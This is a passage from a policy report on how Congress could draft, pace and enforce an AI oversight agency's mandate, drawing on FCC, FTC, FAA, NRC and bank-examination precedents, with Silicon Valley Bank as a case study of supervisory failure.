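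*Loper Bright* came two months after the 2024 order. Three Sixth Circuit judges then interpreted the definitions for themselves in *In re* (2025), focusing on the words "offering of a capability". They reasoned that a provider offers an information service if it gives customers the ability to retrieve films, even if it doesn't store or process them, and that an internet provider plainly does this. The FCC objected that a telephone company would then be offering an information service too, since callers also obtain information. The judges answered that a telephone company merely carries what the speakers create during the call, whereas an internet user retrieves data already stored on a computer.

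They added that they could now "end the FCC's vacillations". The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains that an earlier panel had thought net neutrality was probably a major question, but that the final opinion did not need the major questions doctrine. In March 2025 the full court refused to rehear the case, and in August the rules' supporters decided not to ask the Supreme Court to review it, according to Law360's *In re*.

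Internet providers gained a stable legal position after years of reversals. That position is also rigid, because a future FCC that finds serious abuses cannot simply reclassify broadband. Congress could amend the act, and members introduced bills to create modest net neutrality rules and to put broadband under common carrier duties. California, Washington and New York have their own laws, which the FCC probably cannot override.

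Congress caused much of this trouble by giving the FCC only two legal categories to choose from. The FCC wanted a few conduct rules, but could impose them only by classifying the whole industry as common carriers and then promising not to enforce most of the duties that came with that status, including price controls. An AI bill that sorts products into "high-risk models" with heavy duties and "other software" with almost none could lead to the same dispute.

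### The non-compete rule and a clause in the wrong place

The FTC estimates that about 30 million American workers, one in five, have a contract that stops them from joining or starting a competing business after they leave. The agency began studying these non-compete clauses in 2018, proposed a ban in January 2023 and adopted it in April 2024. It called nearly all such clauses an unfair method of competition but exempted existing agreements with senior executives.

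Section 5 of the FTC Act gave the FTC a broad mandate to prevent unfair methods of competition. To ban noncompete agreements, the agency also needed the power to make binding general rules about such methods. It claimed to find that power in Section 6(g), which lets it "classify corporations" and "make rules and regulations for the purpose of carrying out" the act. In *Ryan LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas ruled on August 20 that Section 6(g) did not grant this power, though an ordinary reader might think it did. The court set aside the ban nationwide two weeks before it was due to take effect.

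She gave several reasons for reading Section 6(g) as a housekeeping clause for the agency's own procedures:

- Congress attached no penalty to it. When Congress wanted an agency's rules to bind companies, it traditionally set a punishment for breaking them.
- It is seventh in a list of twelve powers, almost all of them about investigation, and follows a phrase about classifying corporations.
- It does not refer to Section 5.
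- The FTC itself had denied having such a power until 1962, and had issued no substantive rule under the clause since 1978.

The FTC had a serious argument. A federal appeals court in Washington had held in 1973 that Section 6(g) did allow binding rules. In 1975, Congress added the extra steps for rules on unfair or deceptive practices, but stated that it was not affecting "any authority" the FTC had over unfair methods of competition. The FTC took this as approval of its power. The Dallas judge replied that Congress does not grant a power by leaving it alone. A federal judge in Pennsylvania had sided with the FTC a month earlier.

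The judge also found the ban arbitrary, which would have been enough to strike it down even if the agency had had the power to issue it. The FTC appealed, but its leadership changed with the administration, and in September 2025 it announced that it had voted 3–1 to drop its appeals and accept the result. In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), the new chairman objected that the ban would have voided thirty million contracts and overridden the laws of all fifty states. The agency can still bring cases against individual employers under Section 5. It lost the general rule because the clause it needed was in the wrong part of the statute and had no penalty attached, and a drafter in 1914 could have fixed both defects with one sentence.

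Courts struck down both rules through ordinary statutory interpretation. Neither decision depended on the nondelegation or major questions doctrine, the well-known threats to a broad mandate.

### Two drafts of an AI mandate

Suppose a congressional office wants a commission to oversee frontier developers. Its first draft is short:

> The Commission shall ensure that artificial intelligence is safe and serves the public interest, and may make any rules necessary for that purpose.

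A second draft covers less and spells out more. The numbers are only illustrations.

> (a) The Commission shall reduce the risk that a covered model will cause, or substantially help anyone to cause, (1) mass casualties from a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon; (2) a cyberattack that disables critical infrastructure; or (3) comparable harm through actions that the model's developer cannot stop.
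>
> (b) A covered model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or one that meets a different threshold set under (d).
>
> (c) The Commission may make rules with the force of law that require developers to test covered models for the risks in (a), report the results and protect the models from theft. It may by order delay or prohibit the release of a covered model if it finds a substantial risk of a harm in (a). A developer that violates a rule or order is liable for a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day.
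>
> (d) The Commission may by rule define "substantial risk", and may raise, lower or replace the threshold in (b) if it finds that the change will better identify models capable of causing the harms in (a).
>
> (e) In making a rule, the Commission shall consider its costs and benefits.

**Intelligible principle.** Courts would probably uphold the short draft, because they have upheld "public interest" before. It would be a riskier case than radio, though, because the FCC supervised one industry and this commission could regulate software in every hospital, bank and school. Under *Whitman*, Congress must give more guidance as the power it delegates grows, and this draft has a general policy but almost no boundaries. The second draft should pass easily, since the harms it names supply the policy and the commission can act only on covered models and in the ways listed in (c).

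**Major questions.** If the commission blocked the release of a model that its developer expected to earn billions of dollars, the commission's lawyers would have to find that power in "any rules necessary" under the short draft. Blocking one company's product is also an order, and the short draft mentions only rules. A judge would very likely want something clearer. The second draft grants the power explicitly in (c), but the commission could still overreach. For example, if it used its power over theft to make a developer stop training models altogether, the developer would have a good case.

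Three years later, developers learn to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power. Under the short draft, the commission could claim that the statute already covers these models, but it would have to argue about what counts as "artificial intelligence", and a judge who adopted a narrow reading would bind later commissions until Congress or a higher court changed it. Under the second draft, the commission would lower the threshold by rule, at a speed that depends on the rulemaking procedure. Congress has expressly given it that choice in (d), so a judge would check whether the commission had made the required finding and given good reasons. If the commission lowered the threshold far enough to catch every customer service chatbot, without evidence that such models could cause mass casualties, it should lose in court.

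The second version also avoids the particular mistakes of the two failed rules. It puts the rulemaking power next to the harms that power is meant to address, and it attaches a penalty. The commission can move the threshold, so a model's status doesn't depend forever on how a judge reads a definition written in 2026.

### The danger nobody listed

Critics of this kind of drafting say that it protects the agency in court but makes it less useful, because a list covers only the dangers that worried Congress when it voted. If the next danger were a model that manipulates millions of its users, or something nobody has thought of, the agency could do nothing about it until Congress acted, which is the delay the agency was supposed to prevent.

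The members of Congress who wrote the FTC Act considered listing the unfair practices it would prohibit but decided against it, explaining in their 1914 report that "there is no limit to human inventiveness in this field". They were right about business practices, and their reasoning applies even more strongly to AI, which changes faster than most businesses do.

Vague wording no longer provides the protection these critics want. The government defended its student loan plan by arguing that the whole point of an emergency statute is to let officials respond to the unforeseen, and it lost. Under the short draft, the commission could announce a response to a new danger and then spend two years in court defending its authority to act. Some unforeseen uses would survive, particularly modest ones. Vague wording is weakest when the agency needs to do something large, new and expensive, which a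 new danger from frontier AI could easily require.

It would be better for Congress to let the commission act against an unlisted risk if it finds that the likely harm is as severe as those in (a), and to make the measure expire after, say, 150 days unless Congress extends it. Congress has written a power of this kind into the tariff statutes, with a cap and a time limit. Sunstein wants something similar for "imminent or catastrophic threats". He thinks his commission could probably rely on the good cause exception but would prefer explicit authority. Judges often read a catch-all phrase as covering only things similar to the list before it, so the clause should state its own test of severity rather than end with "and other risks".

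Congress could also give the commission broader power to investigate than to forbid. A commission that can demand reports on any serious risk from a covered model, whether or not the statute lists that risk, would at least see new problems early and could bring Congress evidence for a wider mandate. It would still have to wait for Congress to vote before imposing anything permanent, which is a drawback if the danger grows quickly.

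## Making rules and keeping them current

Under the longer of those two drafts, the commission could lower its computing threshold only by issuing a rule. A federal rule can take from a few months to almost twenty years, depending on the agency and the subject. Congress has a good deal of influence over the timing when it writes the statute, because some of the delay comes from steps it chose to require.

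### A rule in one day

In May 1942, Milton Freeman, a lawyer at the SEC, took a call about a company president in Boston who was buying shares from his own shareholders without telling them that earnings had greatly improved. The agency's rules against fraudulent buying covered only brokers and dealers, as the SEC (1942) explained in its May 21 announcement. Freeman and some colleagues drafted a rule that banned fraud by anyone buying or selling a security, and took it to the commissioners. One of them said, "Well, we're against fraud, aren't we?" The commissioners approved the rule that same day, as Freeman recalled in *Foreword* (1993).

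Rule 10b-5, adopted in 1942, is still the main federal rule against insider trading. It is short and general, so officials and judges could apply it to schemes that nobody had thought of when it was written.

The commissioners adopted the rule without asking for public comments. According to Freeman, they had no idea that investors would use it to sue for damages, which a federal court in Pennsylvania allowed a few years later. He came to fear that the rule was becoming a "loose cannon" and argued for narrower readings of it in court and in print. If the commissioners had taken public comments for a month, someone might have raised the question of private lawsuits at the start.

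Congress passed the APA four years later. An agency that wants to act that quickly today has to fit within one of the exceptions.

### The steps today

The table shows the usual sequence for a large rule. The times are rough, and some rules fall well outside them.

| Step | What happens | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Staff study the problem, estimate costs and draft a proposal | Six months to five years |
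| First White House review | Officials check the draft and ask for changes | About two months |
| Comments | The agency publishes the proposal and anyone may respond | One to two months |
| Final draft | Staff answer the comments and revise the rule | Three months to three years |
| Second White House review | Officials check the final draft | About two months |
| Waiting period | Companies prepare to comply | One month, or two for a major rule |
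| Court challenge | Opponents ask judges to strike down the rule | Four months to two years |

According to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) must show, industry by industry, that employers have the technology to meet a new standard and can afford it. OSHA staff learn this largely by visiting workplaces, but employers can generally refuse these visits. Designing an industry survey and getting White House approval for it takes at least a year. Mine safety inspectors, by contrast, visit every mine at least twice a year, so mine safety regulators know a lot about the hazards before they start drafting a rule. An AI agency without regular access to developers would have the same trouble gathering evidence as OSHA.

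A significant draft then goes to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office. The office generally has 90 days to review it, according to GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). Center for Effective Government's *White House Role in Rulemaking Could Improve, Report Says* puts the typical review at 60 days but reports that one can take 120 or more. Of the 12 rules that GAO tracked through review, 10 were changed. In one, the FDA cut the time that makers of dietary supplements had to keep samples from three years to two. Independent agencies such as the SEC did not have to submit their rules until President Trump ordered them to in February 2025.

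Opponents often keep fighting a rule after the agency publishes the final version. Congress can cancel a new rule by joint resolution, as it did with OSHA's ergonomics standard in 2001. Companies can also challenge a rule in court. OSHA lost two cases over its early standards for benzene, a chemical that causes leukemia, and then took seven years to issue a permanent one.

### How long rules take

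For its 2009 study, GAO randomly picked 16 important rules finished between January 2006 and May 2008 by selected offices of the Transportation Department, the EPA, the FDA and the SEC. The rules took just over four years on average, counting from each agency's own estimate of when work began. The SEC's four averaged just over one year, and the FDA's four averaged seven. GAO warned that the sample did not represent all agencies or all rules.

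The OSHA figures rest on much more data. GAO reviewed all 58 significant standards that OSHA finished between 1981 and 2010 and found that they took an average of seven years and nine months, including three years and three months after the proposal. A standard for scaffolds on construction sites took 19 years. The quickest standard took 15 months and set exposure limits for hundreds of substances at once, but a federal appeals court threw it out because OSHA had not justified each limit separately.

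OSHA is unusually slow. The consumer group Public Citizen found that economically significant rules across the government took an average of about two and a half years from the day an agency first listed the rule in its regulatory agenda. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports that the average rose to over four years when the agency also published an advance notice, an early request for views before any proposal. But agencies may use advance notices mainly for rules that are already difficult. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* reports a median of 13 months and argues that only certain agencies are slow, though a few rules that agencies finished instantly pull the median down.

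GAO's averages also leave out unfinished rules. When GAO reported on OSHA in 2012, OSHA had been working on a silica dust standard since 1997, and it needed four more years to finish it.

The best evidence on how much procedure matters comes from the FTC, because Congress has made it use two different procedures. For its general consumer protection rules, the FTC must follow the Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975, which Congress made stricter in 1980. Besides hearings, the Act requires an advance notice, a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives, and a recommended decision from the hearing officer. Until 2021, the FTC's own regulations added a staff report and another comment period of at least 60 days. For some subjects, Congress has instead told the agency to use ordinary notice and comment.

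*It's Time to Remove the "Mossified" Procedures for FTC Rulemaking* (Lubbers, 2015) measured the time from proposal to final rule under both. The last figure in the table is Lubbers's average as reported in Kelley Drye's *The FTC's Magnuson-Moss Rulemaking Process*.

| FTC rules | Procedure | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 surviving rules from before the change | Ordinary | 2.9 years |
| 7 new rules | Magnuson-Moss | 5.6 years |
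| 9 amendments to older rules | Magnuson-Moss | 5.3 years |
| Rules that Congress specifically ordered, from 1992 on | Ordinary | Less than a year |

Some of the rules Congress ordered were well known. The FTC finished its children's online privacy rule in 190 days, with a public workshop and 132 comments. It revised its telemarketing rule in 364 days despite receiving 64,000 comments.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of procedure. Congress had already told the FTC what the quick rules should cover, so the staff had less to decide. Several of the slow ones continued into the 1980s, when the agency's leaders had little interest in new rules. But the procedure clearly caused some of the delay. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal advisory body, studied eight proceedings in which an average of more than 27 months passed between the end of the hearing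 and the commissioners' first meeting about the rule. ACUS's *Trade Regulation Rulemaking Under the Magnuson-Moss Warranty-Federal Trade Commission Improvement Act* attributes this delay to the huge and badly organized records that the hearings had produced. An AI bill should not copy these steps, and it should state that the ordinary APA procedure applies.

### Faster routes and their price

An agency with good cause can issue a rule without first proposing it and taking public comments. GAO reviewed a random sample of 1,338 final rules from 2003 to 2010 and estimated that agencies had issued about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules without a proposal, often citing good cause.

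Judges read the exception narrowly. In 2012 the EPA used it to issue a rule that let the truck maker Navistar pay a penalty and keep selling engines that exceeded a pollution limit. A federal appeals court struck down the rule because one company's difficulties were not an emergency. Ten years later, the Supreme Court let the government require vaccination for many health workers without taking comments first, because officials wanted the rule in place before the winter flu season. An AI agency could probably make a similar case if attackers were using a newly released model to break into hospitals, but it would have a harder time if it had known about the problem for a year.

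An agency that relies on good cause often issues an **interim final rule**, which takes effect at once and invites comments afterwards. It can use a **direct final rule** for changes that nobody is likely to oppose. This takes effect on a set date unless someone objects. GAO has linked part of the growth in rules issued without a proposal to these two forms. An agency that already has its rule may lose interest in comments. In the sample of 1,338, agencies invited comments on 77 of the 123 major rules they had issued without a proposal, but did not respond to the comments on 26 of those 77.

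The FAA has a faster tool for products already in use. An **airworthiness directive** is a rule that requires operators of a certain type of aircraft or engine to inspect it, repair it or use it differently. The FAA can issue one when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same design. It usually takes public comments first, but can skip them when the danger is urgent. On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. The next day, the FAA issued an emergency directive that grounded about 171 similar aircraft until their operators had inspected them.

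A directive written in days can reflect only what officials know by then. Nine days after a 737 MAX 8 crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA required new instructions for pilots on handling a flight control fault. The directive did not require changes to the aircraft's software, and a second MAX crashed the following March.

The same tool would suit a flaw like the Fable 5 jailbreak. The agency could require every company that runs the affected model to install a fix, without writing a new rule about AI in general. But it would first need a general rule on what makes a model unsafe, and the FAA spent decades writing its equivalent.

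Agencies also save time by adopting technical standards that private bodies have written. Congress let OSHA do this in its first two years without taking comments. Hundreds of OSHA's requirements refer to about 200 such standards or are based on them, and GAO found that the vast majority had not changed since OSHA adopted them, some in the 1970s. When a private body updates its standard, the old edition stays binding until the agency issues another rule. OSHA has no duty to check whether its standards are out of date. The EPA must regularly review certain air quality standards, and its officials told GAO that this had helped them.

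Congress can also set a deadline. Nine of OSHA's 58 standards had timetables set by Congress or a court, and those nine took four years and seven months on average, about half as long as the others. Congress had also excused at least three of the nine from steps such as taking comments, so the deadlines don't explain the whole difference. Deadlines work less well when an agency faces no consequences for missing them. GAO's *Aviation Rulemaking* (2001) found that the FAA had met Congress's requirements in half or fewer of the cases.

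Congress wrote a stronger deadline in 1984, when it told the EPA to set treatment standards for hazardous waste. If the EPA had no standard for a particular waste by May 1990, companies could no longer put that waste in a landfill. This gave industry its own reason to want the EPA to finish. An AI bill could likewise require developers to follow the most recent test protocol published by CAISI if the agency has no testing rule after 18 months.

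### The click-to-cancel rule

An agency that moves quickly through the ordinary procedure can still lose a rule because one document is missing. The FTC's "click-to-cancel" rule would have made canceling a subscription as easy as signing up for one. The agency first asked for views in 2019, proposed the rule in 2023, received more than 16,000 comments and adopted it in October 2024 by three votes to two. Going from proposal to final rule took about 19 months, which is very fast under the Magnuson-Moss procedure.

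The FTC had to publish a preliminary analysis of costs, benefits and alternatives if it expected the rule to affect the economy by $100 million a year or more. It estimated a smaller effect and skipped the analysis. At a hearing in early 2024, an administrative law judge found that the cost would exceed $100 million. The commissioners could then have published the missing analysis and taken comments on it, but they published only the final analysis that comes with a finished rule. Melissa Holyoak, one of the two commissioners who voted against the rule, accused the majority of rushing to finish before the November election.

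Industry groups sued, and a federal appeals court threw out the whole rule in July 2025, less than a week before companies would have had to comply with most of it. The FTC argued that the mistake had harmed nobody, since businesses had commented on the costs anyway. The judges replied that businesses had lost the chance to argue for alternatives while the agency was still deciding.

The FTC lost almost six years of work by pressing on, when going back would probably have taken a few months. The court never had to decide whether easy cancellation was a good idea. Each extra step that a statute requires gives companies another possible ground for challenging a rule.

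### Two years in AI time

If the AI commission made no such mistakes and finished a rule in two years, half the average in GAO's 2009 sample, how far would AI have advanced by then?

METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model can complete half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) both give a doubling time closer to four months.

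The table starts with a model that can do one working day's worth of work, and applies the four-month and seven-month rates.

| Month | Stage of the rule | Task length, doubling every 4 months | Task length, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Staff start collecting evidence | 1 working day | 1 working day |
| 10 | Draft goes to the White House | 6 days | 3 days |
| 12 | Agency publishes the proposal | 8 days | 3 days |
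| 14 | Comment period ends | 11 days | 4 days |
| 20 | Final draft goes to the White House | 32 days | 7 days |
| 22 | Agency publishes the final rule | 45 days | 9 days |
| 24 | Rule takes effect | 64 days | 11 days |

At 89 days per doubling, the last row would be almost 300 working days.

There are good reasons to be careful with these projections. METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, or two working days, so nobody has checked whether the trend holds over most of the table. Progress may slow. A model that can work 64 times as long is not 64 times as dangerous. METR's tasks are also mostly about software, so we can learn little from them about biological weapons.

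Even the delay in the slowest column would be a problem for only some rules. A duty to protect models from theft would make as much sense in month 24 as in month 0. But if the agency exempts models below a certain size because they seemed harmless when its staff collected the evidence, the exemption could be wrong on the day it takes effect.

### Definitions that an agency can update

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock 2026) argues that legislators should leave the definition of a "frontier model" to an agency. Its main example is SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time. The final training run for R1's base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. That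 figure leaves out earlier experiments, so R1's cost was probably closer to the bill's limit than it looks. Still, if SB 1047 had become law, California would have needed a new bill to change the limit.

Legislators can cause as much trouble by choosing the wrong thing to define as by choosing the wrong number. Under the European Union's AI Act, a regulator largely decides which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", but legislators fixed the "model" as the thing to regulate. Winter and Bullock point out that it is now often unclear whether a company that modifies an existing model has made a new one and must meet all the duties that follow.

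They also suggest rules that take effect only if a specified event occurs. This could help a lot with the timeline above. The agency could spend two years now taking comments and completing reviews for a rule on models that can carry out a serious cyberattack on their own, and the rule would then bind as soon as testing revealed such a model.

The usual objection to definitions that are easy to change is that companies can't plan around them. A developer may commit hundreds of millions of dollars to a training run months before the model is ready, and wants to know which rules will apply when it is released. A startup that deliberately stayed below the threshold could suddenly be covered, without the lawyers and security staff needed to comply. Winter and Bullock acknowledge the trade-off. They think California's legislators probably added the $100 million limit to reassure startups, and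 they call it reasonable to worry about unaccountable officials controlling such an important technology. They consider flexibility worth some drawbacks, but they would limit the scope of the agency's power and have Congress and the White House oversee it.

The net neutrality rules suggest that the objection is serious. The FCC reclassified internet access three times in nine years, each time after a different party had won the White House. An AI agency that can quickly tighten a definition can loosen it just as quickly after an election or enough lobbying.

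Agencies can also be slow to update definitions, which weakens the case for flexibility. An agency normally changes a definition by issuing another rule, with a proposal, comments and possibly a lawsuit. The nine FTC amendments that Lubbers measured took 5.3 years on average, nearly as long as new rules under the same procedure. Congress therefore has to give the agency a quick way to change the definition as well as the power to do so. It could require the agency to review the threshold every year, take comments for 30 days and decide within 90.

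Congress could give companies some protection in return by setting outer limits for the threshold and giving newly covered developers six months to comply, except when a model has shown a specific danger in testing. It could also let the agency raise the threshold immediately, since that only relieves companies of duties.

A regulator with a good formula can update a threshold without making a new decision each time. The size above which companies must report a merger to the FTC rises or falls every year with the gross national product, under a method that Congress wrote into law in 2000. Companies know how the FTC will calculate next year's figure before they know the figure itself. Nobody yet has an equally dependable measure of how dangerous an AI model is, so an AI agency would have to use its judgment and explain each decision.

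## Examining companies from the inside

Bank examiners can take up a new problem without waiting for a rule about it, because they can add questions to the examinations they already conduct. By June 2026, examiners at the OCC and the Federal Reserve were discussing AI in every routine examination, according to Tolomia (2026), who cites a Reuters report based on three unnamed sources. The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reports that they asked how banks used AI vendors, how they protected client data and whether they had "kill switches". Neither agency had told banks to adopt particular practices.

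An examiner can also ask for a correction before anyone has proved a violation, whereas an official who enforces a rule usually has to wait until a company breaks it and then collect evidence. For example, a bank examiner who learns that a bank has no plan for a sudden loss of deposits can tell it to write one by a set date, even if the bank has lost no money and broken no rule. Supervisors still have to insist on the correction, and they did not do so in time at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023.

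### How a bank examination works

Suppose a bank with $150 billion in assets has been lending heavily to owners of office buildings. Its examiners have a statutory right to inspect all its affairs and question its officers under oath. Lawyers call these "visitorial powers", and a bank accepts them when it takes a charter or federal deposit insurance.

At a bank of this size, a dedicated team follows the company all year, which the Federal Reserve calls continuous monitoring. The team meets managers every week, month or quarter, and reads the risk reports that the bank prepares for its own executives. The Fed also runs "horizontal" examinations, in which examiners compare several large banks on the same subject. They might find that our bank has made far more office loans than its rivals. A small bank may see examiners only once every 12 or 18 months.

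The examiners then rate the bank under the CAMELS system. They give a score from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) for each of capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, along with an overall score. Liquidity is the bank's ability to pay depositors who want their money back. The Fed rates the bank's parent company separately. Poor ratings can raise the bank's deposit insurance premiums and make it harder to get permission to buy other banks.

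If the office loans worry the examiners, they write a **matter requiring attention** (MRA), a formal finding, sent to the bank's directors, of a problem the bank must correct. The Fed has a more urgent version, the "matter requiring immediate attention". The examiners agree on a deadline with the bank and later check whether it has fixed the problem. OCC examiners were writing up such matters in 1951, fifteen years before Congress gave the banking agencies the power to issue cease-and-desist orders, as the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) point out in the Federal Register (2026).

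If the bank ignores the finding, the agency can propose a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement about what the bank will fix. The agency can then order the bank to stop an "unsafe or unsound practice" that it has engaged in or is about to engage in. The bank can normally contest the charge at a hearing first. But if the practice is likely to weaken the bank before the hearing ends, the agency can issue a temporary order that takes effect immediately. It can also fine a bank that behaves recklessly, and the FDIC can end the bank's deposit insurance, which few banks would survive.

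### Inspectors at the reactor

The NRC stations its own employees at nuclear power plants. It began the program in the late 1970s and extended it to every plant site after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. At least two resident inspectors usually work at each site. They visit the control room, watch maintenance crews and read the operators' logs. Specialists join them for larger inspections. The NRC has traditionally moved resident inspectors to another site after seven years at most.

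The NRC's regulations cover practical matters that an AI bill could easily overlook. A nuclear plant's owner must give inspectors free office space and let them go wherever regular employees can go, subject to the same security and radiation checks. Employees may not warn their colleagues that an inspector is coming. Without that rule, a resident inspector would mostly see what the company had prepared.

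Even so, resident inspectors can miss a serious problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that boric acid, leaking for years, had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick held back the cooling water. NRC staff had known that filters kept clogging and that workers kept cleaning acid deposits off the air coolers, but an NRC task force later concluded that nobody had put these signs together.

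### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology startups and their investors. Its parent company grew from $71 billion in assets to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, as startups deposited the venture capital they had raised. Most of these deposits were above the $250,000 limit for federal insurance. SVB put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value, and customers began to withdraw their money. A bank in that position can wait for its bonds to mature, unless depositors withdraw so much that it has to sell the bonds at a loss.

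The Federal Reserve was SVB's main federal supervisor, working through its regional bank in San Francisco. Seven weeks after SVB failed, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own supervision of the bank. In the cover letter, the Fed's head of supervision, Michael Barr, wrote that Fed supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action".

| Date | What happened | Time before failure |
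|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Examiners rate SVB's liquidity "strong" and everything else "satisfactory" | 22 months |
| November 2, 2021 | Six findings on liquidity, two of them for immediate attention | 16 months |
| May 31, 2022 | Three findings for immediate attention, on the board, risk management and internal audit | 9 months |
| August 17, 2022 | First downgrade since at least 2017; supervisors plan a memorandum of understanding | 7 months |
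| November 15, 2022 | First finding on interest rate risk | 4 months |
| December 1, 2022 | Examiners warn senior Fed officials that liquidity is SVB's greatest exposure in a recession | 3 months |
| March 8, 2023 | SVB announces a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it has sold | 2 days |
| March 9, 2023 | Depositors withdraw over $40 billion | 1 day |

SVB's managers expected depositors to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10, and California's bank regulator closed the bank that day. Together with the money already withdrawn, that came to about 85% of the bank's deposits. By comparison, the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* cites estimates that Wachovia lost about $10 billion in deposits over eight days in 2008 and Washington Mutual $19 billion over sixteen. SVB's failure cost the Deposit Insurance Fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to beSpacific.

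SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The oldest dated from June 2019, and 12 called for immediate attention. Judging by their titles in the Fed's list, 13 concerned computer systems, data or cybersecurity, and 10 concerned the weaknesses the Fed blamed for the failure: six were about liquidity, one about interest rates, and three about the board, risk management and internal audit.

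The examiners had noticed the interest rate problem in 2020, 2021 and 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, but until November 2022 they only advised the bank about it. They spent more than seven months on the memorandum of understanding, which was still a draft when the bank closed.

The Fed's reviewers found several reasons for the delay. Until 2021 SVB belonged to a group of smaller banks with lighter supervision, and in 2018 the Fed had raised the group's upper limit from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion. Staff told the reviewers that senior officials did not want them to apply the stricter standards early. When SVB outgrew that group, the Fed had to build a new team, which grew from about eight people to 15 by the end of 2022, five fewer than the Fed had approved. In late 2021 this team considered rating SVB's governance deficient but held back, partly because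 the previous team had called the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier.

Staff also described a change in culture under the previous head of supervision. They felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. No written policy required this, but examiners kept collecting evidence when they already had enough to act. In 2021, they dropped a planned agreement on SVB's computer systems because they expected policymakers not to support it.

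The Fed was judging itself here, and not everyone accepts its account. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* agrees that managers and supervisors failed but blames the rest on inflation and the Fed's interest rate increases rather than the lighter rules. The Fed's reviewers concede that stricter requirements might not have saved the bank. However, the Fed's inspector general reached a similar view of the examiners' work. Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found, among other things, that supervision had not kept up with the bank's changing risks.

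Either way, the examiners had access. They had issued 54 findings since 2019, and they knew from their monitoring that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion during 2022. They could have acted on this information, but nothing required them to do so by a certain date.

Congress had tried to create such an obligation in 1991, after regulators had let insolvent savings and loan associations stay open for years. If a bank's capital falls below set levels, its regulator must restrict it, and at the lowest level must generally close it within 90 days. SVB never triggered these steps because its reported capital left out most of the losses on its bonds. An AI agency would have no equivalent of a capital ratio, but Congress could make a missed deadline the trigger instead. If a developer did not fix a serious finding on time, the agency would have 30 days to issue an order or explain in writing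 why it had not. Examiners might classify fewer findings as serious to avoid triggering this duty, so someone outside the examination team would have to review their grading.

### The same bank under two examiners

Results also depend on who does the examining. State-chartered banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, and for many of them the two take turns conducting examinations. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation as a natural experiment. Both agencies rated the same banks on the same scale, so a difference in ratings would not simply mean that one agency supervised worse banks. The law also fixed the schedule in advance, so a bank's condition did not determine which agency examined it. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the main sample covered state banks with less than $10 billion in assets and a rating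 of 3 or better, from 1996 to 2010.

Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. The published abstract of *Inconsistent Regulators* reports that state examiners raised ratings more often, partly reversing the federal downgrades. A bank could therefore be downgraded one year and upgraded the next without changing much. Banks also reported more bad loans under federal examiners, presumably because those examiners made them acknowledge losses sooner.

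Two findings suggest that the federal examiners were often seeing real problems. Agarwal and colleagues found that a bank was more likely to get into severe trouble later if its state examiner had been relatively lenient. In a 2012 draft, they had also reported more bank failures in states with more lenient supervision. Tough ratings alone would not show that the problems were real, because a federal examiner who marked down healthy banks would also look tough in this study.

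The 2013 version pointed to two causes of state leniency. State examiners worried more about the local economy, and they had fewer people and less money. It found no support for the usual explanation, the "revolving door", in which officials are soft on an industry because they hope for jobs in it. The 2012 draft had put some of the blame on the industry's influence.

The study covers small banks without resident teams, so its numbers cannot be applied to AI. But the concern about the local economy could easily have a federal counterpart. A federal official who sees an American AI developer as the country's best hope against China may hesitate to give it a poor rating, just as a state official may hesitate to downgrade a bank that lends to half the county. Congress could copy the study's design by having two teams take turns examining each developer. If one team consistently found fewer problems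 than the other, the agency would at least know to investigate why.

### Less room for examiners

Since 2025 the banking agencies have been narrowing what examiners can do. In November 2025 the Fed decided that a large bank's parent company could still count as "well managed" if one of its three ratings was in the milder of two deficient grades. SVB's parent had that combination of ratings in August 2022.

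The OCC and the FDIC went further with a rule proposed in October 2025, issued in August 2026 and effective from November 2. It defines "unsafe or unsound practice", which Congress never defined. Courts had often relied on a description that John Horne, a banking official, gave Congress in 1966 of imprudent conduct whose "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss. Under the new definition, a practice must be imprudent and, if continued, likely to materially harm the bank's financial condition or create a material risk of loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund. Conduct that has already caused material harm also counts.

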